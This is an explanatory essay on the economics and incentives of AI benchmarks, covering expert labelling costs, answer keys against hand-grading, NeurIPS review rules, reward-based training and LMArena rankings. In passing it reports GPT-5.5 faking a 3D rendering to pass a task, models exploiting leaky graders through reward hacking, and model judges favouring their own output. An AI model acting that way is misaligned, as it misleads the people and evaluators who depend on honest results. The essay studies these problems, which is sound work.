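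On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a correct answer cost $25.38 on average when the choice was between an expert and GPT-4o mini, a small model. An evaluator could always have hired the expert, so the expert's average price must be at least that much, which is more than 20,000 times what Snow and colleagues paid per label. With o1, a stronger model, in place of GPT-4o mini, the average cost of a correct answer fell to $8.07.

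The formula assumes that somebody recognizes the correct answer when a model produces it. For questions like these, that usually takes an expert or an expert-written key, and the formula leaves out this cost. It also assumes that the experts who write these keys are almost always right, though their keys contain errors too.

AI developers have created a large market for this sort of expertise. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes how one supplier, Mercor, depends on a few very large customers. Handshake, a rival that began as a job site for graduates, hires lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. The Information reports that Handshake's gross revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from at most $10 million a year earlier.

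Most of this money probably goes to training models rather than to benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to what a benchmark costs. But a university group that wants a lawyer to write test questions may have to compete with these companies for the lawyer's time.

Academic groups often handle the cost by hiring students. *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,435 queries to test how well search systems find documents that help answer specialist questions. Its "expert" annotators ranged from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, and each worked on questions from their own field. The base rate was $7 an hour. Each question took an annotator about ten minutes and a validator another four, so it cost roughly $1.63 at that rate.

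That is just below the US minimum wage, but most of the team worked at universities in Asia, and they considered the pay competitive with what teaching assistants earned there. The team's level of expertise probably matters more for a benchmark than its pay. A medical student can judge whether a web page helps to answer a textbook question, but a question that would stump a consultant usually needs another consultant to judge the answer.

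*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) got expert answers more cheaply by taking them from 432 published Chinese court judgments. The benchmark tests whether a model asks a legal client for missing facts and then predicts the outcome of the case. Judges had already done the most skilled work, deciding the cases, at public expense. The team paid 16 undergraduates $7 an hour and two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. All the human work, including preliminary studies, cost $2,030.

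### When models do the labelling

Models have taken over much of the work that crowdworkers used to do, and people increasingly check what the models produce. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares crowdworkers paid £9 an hour, students, and Gemma 3, a language model given 30 examples to imitate. All three marked what sentences from German restaurant reviews praised or criticized, such as the food or the service.

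The researchers ran the model five times on each sentence and took a majority vote, much as Snow and colleagues had combined the labels of ten strangers. All five runs can make the same mistake, but so can several people. Two of the students misread the instructions in the same way and marked a topic as neutral whenever a sentence didn't mention it.

To compare the groups, Donhauser and colleagues needed a standard that none of the groups had produced. Two experienced annotators independently labelled 924 test sentences, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines as they went. The model could do a crowdworker's job, but people still had to label sentences carefully to measure how well it did.

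MRMR used models even more heavily. One model searched for web pages that might help with each question, and another judged whether they did. Students then judged the same pages. Zhang and colleagues kept a page only if the student and the model agreed, which eliminated 30% to 60% of the pages, depending on the field. They also dropped any calculation problem that GPT-5 answered incorrectly.

This avoids a lot of argument over difficult cases, but it also means a person could never overrule the model and keep the case in the benchmark. Some of the discarded pages must have been ambiguous. On others, the student was probably right and the model wrong, and those pages would have been especially useful for testing models.

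In LexPilot, a model extracted the facts of each case and wrote two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer, one complete and one with crucial facts missing. Two legal experts each checked and corrected the material for 216 cases in 12 hours. That gave them a little over three minutes per case to compare the extracted facts with the judgment, check both conversations and remove personal details. Working this quickly keeps the cost very low, but it leaves little time to notice a subtle legal mistake.

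### When an answer key pays for itself

An invented example shows how many models an evaluator has to test before an answer key costs less than grading by hand.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and an expert who charges $95 an hour needs two hours to write each question and its answer. The key costs

$$500 \times 2 \times \$95 = \$95{,}000$$

and a program can then mark any number of models for very little. Without a key, an expert might spend 15 minutes grading each answer by hand, which costs

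$$500 \times 0.25 \times \$95 = \$11{,}875$$

for every model. The two totals are equal at eight models, and from the ninth onwards the key is cheaper.

This break-even point depends only on how long it takes to write an item compared with grading an answer, which here is eight times as long. The number of questions doesn't affect it, and neither does the hourly rate, which appears in both sums. Paying experts more would therefore make both a key and hand-grading more expensive without changing which is cheaper. LexPilot's entire human budget would pay for about ten of these questions.

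The example somewhat overstates the extra work an answer key takes, because someone has to write the questions for a hand-graded test too. If writing the question takes one of the two hours, the key adds only one hour, and the break-even point falls to four models.

Repeated testing lowers it further. Humanity's First Exam tests 18 models six times each, so it needs 108 answers per prompt. At the prices above, grading that many answers by hand for 500 questions would cost about $1.28 million. A developer that compares dozens of versions of a model during training would soon spend more than that. Hand-grading is barely practical at this scale, so test designers are likely to drop any question that can't be marked quickly.

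One task in LexPilot used 864 conversations, and ten models each responded to every conversation five times, for a total of about 43,200 responses. The two experts graded a sample of responses, taking about a minute for each. At that speed, grading every response in this one task would have cost about $10,800, more than five times the project's whole human budget.

Instead, a language model did the grading, and the experts graded 300 responses, at a cost of $150, to see whether they agreed with it. LexPilot still depended on human labels, since people checked the case facts and courts supplied the verdicts. But its budget shows why evaluators favor model judges, which can keep the cost of human grading almost the same however many models are tested.

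Hand-grading makes most sense when there are few models and the work is too varied for an answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded by hand when it tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) admit that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks, but argue that it is worthwhile because ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. In the first round, in October 2026, the two leading models tied at 65%.

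In a second round in November, the extra work revealed a gap between two models that are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

This is good evidence that easily graded tests can miss something that matters at work, though some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks or the tastes of one organization's staff. The gap might not have shown up with a model as the grader, since Hong reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

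Six models is also below the break-even point of eight in the invented example, so hand-grading could be cheaper for a study of this size even if somebody knew how to write an answer key. But Epoch's graders worked from a rubric, so Epoch had to pay for writing the criteria as well as applying them.

### Benchmarks from the companies that sell labels

Some companies that sell expert labour now publish their own benchmarks. One is Surge AI, whose customers use its experts to train and evaluate models. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) includes 50 tax assignments, with 1,789 files of returns, ledgers, letters and receipts. Tax professionals wrote the assignments and the grading criteria, and each assignment went through three layers of expert review. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

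A company that sells expert judgement has an interest in developers believing that their models still fall far short of professionals, because that belief gives them a reason to buy more of the professionals' time. A difficult benchmark also advertises the people who made it. The company has little to gain from showing that evaluators can do without expert judgement.

A strict scoring rule can make a model look much further from professional quality than its average score would. On the tax test, an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet 82% of the criteria on average but pass only about 10% of the time. A strict threshold is reasonable for a tax return, where one mistake can be expensive. But readers who see only a pass rate of 10.8% can't tell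 whether the model got most of the work right.

The company still has a strong case for human judgement. In one assignment, a client called Anna has moved out of her flat and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. OpenAI's Astra correctly replied that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But in five attempts it never mentioned that Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. Claude Opus mentioned it every time. Both models would have received full marks under an answer key that recorded only "either date qualifies".

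Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* argues that academics often build benchmarks on "shoestring budgets" and that the answers are often wrong. It objects particularly to tests made up of multiple-choice or other questions with easily verified answers, because few people use chatbots for such things. One example is a test that checks whether a model can use the letter n at least three times. The paper also points out that no multiple-choice question could measure how well a model writes poetry.

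Epoch AI's results also support the complaint about easily graded tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an article about the Remote Labor Index test, gives an example of why it is hard to replace human graders with a model. GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design, and a grader could catch this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. An AI grader that can't use the software any better than the model it is grading will probably miss the fake.

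These examples show that some answers need an expert's attention, but an expert may not have to grade every one. It took a tax professional to realize that Anna needed to know about the deadline. Once that requirement is in the rubric, another model can probably check whether an answer mentions August 2027. A faked 3D design is harder to check, because a grader may have to inspect each new file. Surge AI's argument is therefore stronger for deciding what a good answer contains than for checking each answer against that standard.

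Evaluators who don't sell labels may still depend on companies that do. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks that it made with 14 specialized data partners. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the firm chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to have the greatest impact, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They argue that many other tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate.

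## What conferences and reviewers reward

A company may win customers by publishing a benchmark, but an academic group mostly gets a paper. The AI papers that help a career most appear at a few large conferences, so reviewers there influence which benchmarks people build. There is little direct evidence that these reviewers insist on human answer keys, but conference rules, acceptance figures and two assessments of published benchmarks suggest where a key helps.

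### From neglected topic to crowded track

Until 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had no separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, wrote that it accepted fewer than five papers a year on new datasets, plus about ten that compared algorithms across many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing guidelines that suited algorithms better than data. Papers that reported a record score on a famous dataset were also easier to publish than papers that tested on less familiar real-world data.

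Their announcement begins by citing Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed 53 AI practitioners for a 2021 paper called *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The interviewees said that neglected data problems caused failures much later, and that people got little credit for preventing them.

Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025. In its first year, the track received 484 papers and accepted 174 (36%), according to Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. By 2024 the acceptance rate had fallen to 25.3%, almost the same as the main conference's 25.8%, but the track still accepted about 460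 papers that year.

In *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*, NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers the track accepted in 2025 introduced a dataset. Without the same figure for rejected papers, it's hard to know whether reviewers preferred datasets or most submissions included one. Either way, a student looking to the track for examples would mostly have found papers that introduced datasets.

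For 2026 the organizers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. The chairs say in their NeurIPS (2026) announcement that they want papers that study evaluation itself, including critiques of existing benchmarks, and they describe benchmarks as just one form of evaluation. The track doesn't seem to have low status now, since three of the nine papers that received best-paper or runner-up awards from NeurIPS (2026) came from it.

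### What the 2026 rules require

NeurIPS does not require human labels. In its 2026 call for papers and reviewer guidelines, it doesn't ask for human-written answers, a minimum number of annotators or a measure of how well annotators agree.

Two hypothetical papers show what the rules require. One presents 1,000 new chemistry questions with expert-written answers. The other presents a method that scores models by how consistently they answer reworded versions of existing public questions, without using the stored answers.

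The chemistry team has more to do before reviewers read its paper. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires authors to host new data where reviewers can open it without asking permission, such as on Hugging Face or Kaggle, and to supply a Croissant file, a standard machine-readable description of a dataset. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) add in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now cover the data's limitations, possible biases and intended use. The consistency team can skip these steps because the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ exempts papers that introduce no new data.

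Software then checks the chemistry team's links, hosting and metadata, and reviewers receive a report. The report doesn't cover whether the chemistry is right, so reviewers have to judge that themselves. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines forbid them to use language models in this track.

Reviewers judge both papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but look for different things in each. For a benchmark, they consider whether another team could re-run it and whether it allows reliable comparisons between methods. For a scoring method, they consider whether it is statistically sound and whether it would change the conclusions people draw from existing benchmarks. Neither paper has to beat a baseline (the best or standard earlier result). A new way of framing an evaluation can be original enough, and the track also welcomes careful negative results.

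If anything, the formal rules make it harder to involve people. Researchers who submit user studies or other evaluations centred on human participants have to document ethics approval and confirm that they paid participants fairly.

In principle, the consistency team has a good chance, but a reviewer will want to know why anyone should believe that a consistent model is correct. The team can answer most quickly by showing that its new scores agree with scores from a human answer key. NeurIPS doesn't require this comparison, but it probably encourages it by asking whether a method changes conclusions on existing benchmarks, most of which have stored answers.

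Another rule, which affects the chemistry team's key, lets authors keep part of a dataset private so that developers can't train on it. The public part must still be the paper's main contribution, so a team that wants to publish a dataset can't withhold the whole test the way DARPA withheld its transcripts.

### What accepted benchmarks look like

Most accepted benchmarks have stored answers, as we would expect if reviewers favoured them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences to assess their construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability or trait it claims to measure.

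They began with 46,114 papers, most of which had nothing to do with benchmarks. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then removed another 77 and answered 21 questions about each of the rest. (The researchers also compared the model's screening with human decisions on 50 papers, much as people who propose label-free methods usually test them against labels.)

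| How benchmarks score answers | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a stored answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| A language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

About 181 of the 445 benchmarks relied on exact matching alone, while only eight relied on human ratings alone. Authors often used answers that people had written in advance, but they rarely had people grade the models' answers.

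These figures don't show how many of the stored answers came from people. Nearly a third of the benchmarks included material generated by language models, and a program can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem. Bean and colleagues measured a strong preference for fixed answers, but any preference for answers from people has to be inferred.

They also looked only at accepted papers. To find out what reviewers reject, someone would have to read the reviews. NeurIPS publishes these for accepted papers, so someone could count how often reviewers ask for human validation or annotator agreement. But a rejected paper's reviews become public only if its authors choose to release them. If reviewers turned down a label-free method for lack of human labels, the evidence might well be in a private review.

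Reviewers evidently don't require much support for an answer key. Of the benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, and only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. NeurIPS accepted the paper into the same track, so the organizers are at least open to this sort of criticism.

Bean and colleagues give some credit for human checking. In a worked example about GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they note that annotators tested the dataset for reliability before its release. But they don't treat human labels as good practice in themselves. They want researchers who use human raters to describe the raters' demographics and to reduce possible bias in recruiting and instructing them. For subjective questions, they advise against combining several people's judgements into one correct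 answer and requiring an exact match, because the disagreement may be real.

Their own work shows how hard such judgements are. Pairs of experts assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce.

*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed fewer benchmarks on more criteria. The team drew 46 criteria from a literature review and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, model developers and researchers. At least two members of the team then scored each of 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on every criterion and agreed on a final score.

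The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design but 6.1 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing their published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0.

Several of the design criteria favour tests that people can check. A benchmark gets credit for involving domain experts, reporting how well humans perform and having a validated method of automatic scoring. None of these criteria requires an answer key, but it is hard to report how often people are right without one. A benchmark made of unsolved problems would probably get no credit for human performance. Since this is one of 14 equally weighted design criteria, the benchmark would lose at most $15/14$, or about 1.1 points on the 15-point scale,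 which is a fairly small penalty if it does everything else well.

Reuel and colleagues also mention a rule from bioinformatics that researchers shouldn't use the methods they are testing to create the reference answers. For language models, this is a good reason not to let a model write the reference answers for its own benchmark, and for most questions the obvious alternative is to have a person write them.

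### A dataset to cite

Three pressures could favour answer keys even without a rule that requires them. One is that academics need citations. A dataset is a good source of them because every team that tests a model on it has a reason to cite its paper. When NeurIPS started its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, it promised that accepted papers would appear in the official proceedings, so a dataset could earn citations in the same way as an algorithm.

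Reuel and colleagues count acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue as one of their 46 criteria for benchmark quality, because they see it as a sign of outside scrutiny. That seems reasonable, but it means that a test reviewers find unfamiliar can be rejected by a conference and then rated lower because it wasn't published.

Reviewers also find it easier to assess a dataset that doesn't change. NeurIPS may remove a paper if its authors change the dataset after the deadline in a way that invalidates the reviews. A file of questions and stored answers can easily stay unchanged. A forecasting test is harder to review because some of its answers may not exist until months after the deadline.

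None of this requires people to supply the answers. NeurIPS accepts programs that generate test data, and also simulated environments in which a program can check whether a model succeeded. Researchers who need something citable therefore have a reason to build datasets and tools in general. That need gives them a reason to collect human labels only when the labels make a dataset worth using, as they would for the chemistry questions.

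### A number to compare

Researchers also want scores they can compare with those in earlier papers, which is a stronger reason to use a stored answer key. A program can mark a new model's answers exactly as it marked an old model's three years before. A team using human graders would have to find the same people again or show that the new ones are equally strict.

Small differences between models make this harder. Outside their 46 criteria, Reuel and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should be able to detect an improvement of 1%. Suppose that two models' true scores differ by $\delta$, and that exactly one of them is right on a fraction $d$ of the questions. For a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the number of questions must be about

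$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the questions and their scores differ by one percentage point, a benchmark needs about 3,800 questions to detect the gap. Grading that many answers by hand, at 15 minutes each and $95 an hour, would cost roughly $90,000 for each model. A researcher who wants to report a one-point gain has little choice but to use automatic scoring, and the most familiar method is to check answers against a stored key.

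People who study benchmarks often leave out hand-graded ones for the same reason. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded any benchmark that required human evaluation so that they could automate the scoring. This was sensible for a study of that size, but it means that their findings about how benchmarks relate to each other don't cover hand-graded ones.

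Desai and colleagues compared how the models ranked on different benchmarks. Rankings should be more similar between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities. But rankings on reasoning tests and knowledge tests, for example, were often as similar as rankings on two tests of the same ability. Rankings on safety tests with the same stated subject often had little in common. Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

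BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, but models' accuracy rankings on it were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. They can compare it with the scores of earlier models, but it may measure reasoning more than bias.

Reuel and colleagues found something similar with MMLU, which developers of leading models kept reporting alongside GPQA without mentioning the difference in quality. The researchers suggest that developers may assume reviewers want to see a wide range of metrics, but this is a guess, since neither study asked reviewers what they wanted. *Position* urges reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record benchmark score. This suggests that some reviewers do, but *Position* is an opinion piece and doesn't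 measure how often.

The 2026 rules should weaken this pressure, because authors no longer need to outperform anyone. But they still have to convince reviewers that a new evaluation is useful, and comparing it with familiar scores remains an easy way to do that.

### A judgement within a month

The main review period in 2026 lasted just under four weeks, and most reviewers have other jobs. A benchmark may contain thousands of questions in a field that the reviewer doesn't know. In the 2025 track's survey, 11% of reviewers admitted that they had relied on the paper alone without inspecting the dataset. The true share may be higher, because only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers responded, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average.

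Of the reviewers who responded, 70% said a checklist of technical requirements helped them assess papers more efficiently. But such a checklist covers things like licences and broken links, and a dataset can pass every item even if its answer key is badly flawed.

It is harder to decide which of two competent papers is better. The 2025 chairs found that scores in the track tended to be high and close together, partly because a dataset is less likely than an algorithm to be "technically incorrect". They called judging the merit of a dataset or benchmark "highly subjective". To separate papers with similar scores, they asked senior area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, to rank them. The senior area chairs also had to describe in writing the merits of any paper that scored below the track average of 4.25.

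When papers are this close, features that a reviewer can recognize quickly probably matter more. The chemistry team can report that PhDs wrote its 1,000 questions and that a second expert agreed with 95% of the answers, which a reviewer can grasp in a few seconds. The consistency team has to explain why and when stable answers should be a sign of correct ones. The explanation takes longer to read, and a reviewer may find a mistake in it.

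No study has tested this directly, and there is some evidence against it. Some authors in the 2025 survey complained that reviewers cared too much about novel methods and too little about real-world impact. Such reviewers might prefer the consistency paper, even if it took them longer to understand.

An answer key is also of limited help with checking. NeurIPS admits that its reviewers don't cover enough specialist fields, so for the hardest benchmarks many reviewers, like other users, will have to trust the experts who wrote the answers.

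## What developers, buyers and governments gain from quick grading

Academics use automatically graded tasks to compare models, but AI developers can also use them to train models. A task is therefore much more useful to a developer if a program can grade it than if a person has to grade every attempt. Most buyers and governments don't train models, but automatic grading gives them an inexpensive way to compare products or check a company's claims about its products.

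### Training on the checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. For chatbots, the reward originally came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open language model, replaced that second model with a function that checks whether an answer is correct, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

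*ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes several answers.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The cycle repeats with another question.

In *Tulu 3*, training tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

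$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is the checker's verdict on answer $y$ to question $x$. The second term penalizes the model more as its answers drift from those it gave before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty helps stop the model from earning rewards in ways that ruin its other abilities.

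A benchmark's scoring program can often supply $v$ with little change. GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, has separate training and test questions with answers in the same form, so one program can mark both. The method improved the *Tulu 3* model's GSM8K score while its performance on other tasks held steady.

Training requires grading many attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for an Epoch AI newsletter, explain that common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 73% chance ($1 - 0.98^{64}$) of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

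At the rates used earlier (15 minutes per answer and $95 an hour), an expert would take 16 hours to grade those 64 attempts at one question by hand, at a cost of $1,520. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task, including its automatic grader, at between $200 and $2,000. So one round of hand-grading could cost as much as the task, and training would have to wait for the expert to finish.

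This market now seems to be larger than the market for benchmarks. An employee of a company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that customers requested tasks for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, which used to supply AI developers mainly with human-labelled data, now sell training tasks too. If most of the money for building graded tasks comes from training budgets, benchmark makers who need paying customers have a good reason to choose tasks that a machine can grade.

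Training also demands more of a checker than testing does. A set of tests that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, so a model can be rewarded repeatedly for the same mistake. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named such cheating, known as reward hacking, as their main worry about quality.

There is mixed evidence on how much a poor grader matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak grader improved on an outside test, HealthBench, for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, it was still improving at the end. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It doesn't establish which kinds of error do harm, and the kind of error may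 explain why the results differ. Random mistakes should partly cancel out over many attempts, but a model can learn to exploit predictable ones.

### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei has turned the value of checking into a general rule. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

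1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Wei adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that one that didn't "would struggle to become popular". Most fail the fifth because they mark each answer either right or wrong, but he notes that averaging many marks gives a graded score.

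None of these conditions requires a person to have written the answer. Anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules, for example. A stored answer is one way to speed up checking that would otherwise be slow, as with a competition maths problem that takes an hour to solve. Wei calls this front-loading the work. If he is right about what developers need, a good general verifier should serve them as well as an answer key, and probably better, because it isn't limited to a fixed set of questions.

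His evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He argues that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But researchers rarely built benchmarks that are hard to verify, so there is little record of how quickly AI improves at such tasks. The law also applies only to easily checked tasks that are "possible to solve", so it is hard to refute with an example of a task that AI can't do.

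His claim about popularity is easier to test.

### What companies put in their announcements

One measure of a benchmark's popularity is how often companies mention it when they launch a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. GPQA Diamond and the coding test LiveCodeBench came next in their ranking, which is also based on how many developers used each benchmark.

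Baack and colleagues didn't classify the benchmarks by grading method, but their top 15 fit Wei's claim well. Eleven compare answers with a stored key. Three run a model's code against tests, and the last, IF-Eval, uses small programs to check whether a model followed instructions such as a word limit. None relies on human votes or an expert's rubric.

More recent announcements seem similar, at least for coding. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of the 26 public coding benchmarks reported in those releases, each task specifies in advance what the software should do, and grading checks whether the model achieved it. None of the 26 is documented as assessing whether the requested behaviour was a good idea, which human programmers often have to judge.

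When models outgrow a benchmark, developers tend to move to a harder one they can grade the same way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, a test on which several models had passed 90%. Developers now prefer tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which also have stored answers.

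A benchmark can be quick to grade and still be little used. In Baack and colleagues' data, 146 benchmarks, or 63.2% of the total, were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared with a single model. A buyer comparing two new models would often have found few benchmarks reported for both. Developers also described the same test differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, and others listed it under reasoning or agents.

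Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. They point out that developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them on their own models, and that none of the 231 dealt with safety or bias. They excluded the more technical documents where companies usually report safety results, so this is evidence about what developers advertise, not about everything they test.

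A benchmark's accuracy doesn't seem to matter much for its popularity either. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after the report. This counts against Wei's fourth condition, or at least suggests that a benchmark can become popular when its scores only appear to track quality. OpenAI's launch of o3 shows another weakness in advertising with benchmark scores, since the company had funded FrontierMath, one of the tests it quoted.

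### A popular ranking without an answer key

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the clearest counterexample to Wei's claim. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site has no answer key, and two visitors can reasonably disagree about which poem or explanation is better.

| Wei's condition | Stored answer key | LMArena votes |
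|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Usually | Often not |
| Checking in seconds | Yes | Only for short answers |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, with enough visitors |
| Verdict tracks quality | If the key is right | Weakly for one vote, better for thousands |
| Ranks solutions | Only by averaging | Yes, after many votes |

The site still became very popular. Baack and colleagues used its ranking to help choose the 11 developers they studied. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

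LMArena avoids the cost of human grading because visitors vote in return for free use of the models. The investment researcher Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts their number at more than five million a month in 2025. LMArena charges developers for evaluations according to how many votes and prompts they use. Few benchmark makers could copy this, because few people would grade work such as tax returns unpaid. Wei's claim therefore still describes most benchmarks, but LMArena shows that plentiful judgement can make up for a lack of agreement. Artificial Analysis's index, which now gives 20% of its weight to evaluations graded only by rubrics or comparisons, also supports this.

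The ranking turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks players in some sports. On the scale that LMArena uses, a model with score $s_A$ should beat one with score $s_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. The formula assumes that each score is a fair estimate of the model's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails when a developer tests many versions privately and publishes only the best. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

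The top score in a group is probably partly luck. If $N$ equally good versions have scores with a random error of $\sigma$ points, the highest score will on average be $c_N\sigma$ too high, where $c_N$ is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.25 for 50. A simple calculation puts $\sigma$ at about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, so the top scorer of 50 equally good versions would look about 14 points better than it is.

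LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points, or less than two extra wins in every hundred contests. LMArena adds that the effect fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain from a simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. A 100-point gain from 10 versions would require their scores to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily, and this seems right.

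Their experiments on the real site are more useful. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As LMArena replies, the margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains. Two different versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error only just overlap, so at least part of that difference was probably real.

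LMArena sees no harm in a developer using the site to find its best version. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to every developer. It plans to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in after release. New votes would remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing, out of 27 versions, the one whose style voters like most. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site skipped this problem in its first reply, and he thinks selective publication encourages vendors to game the ranking. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview quoted by *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

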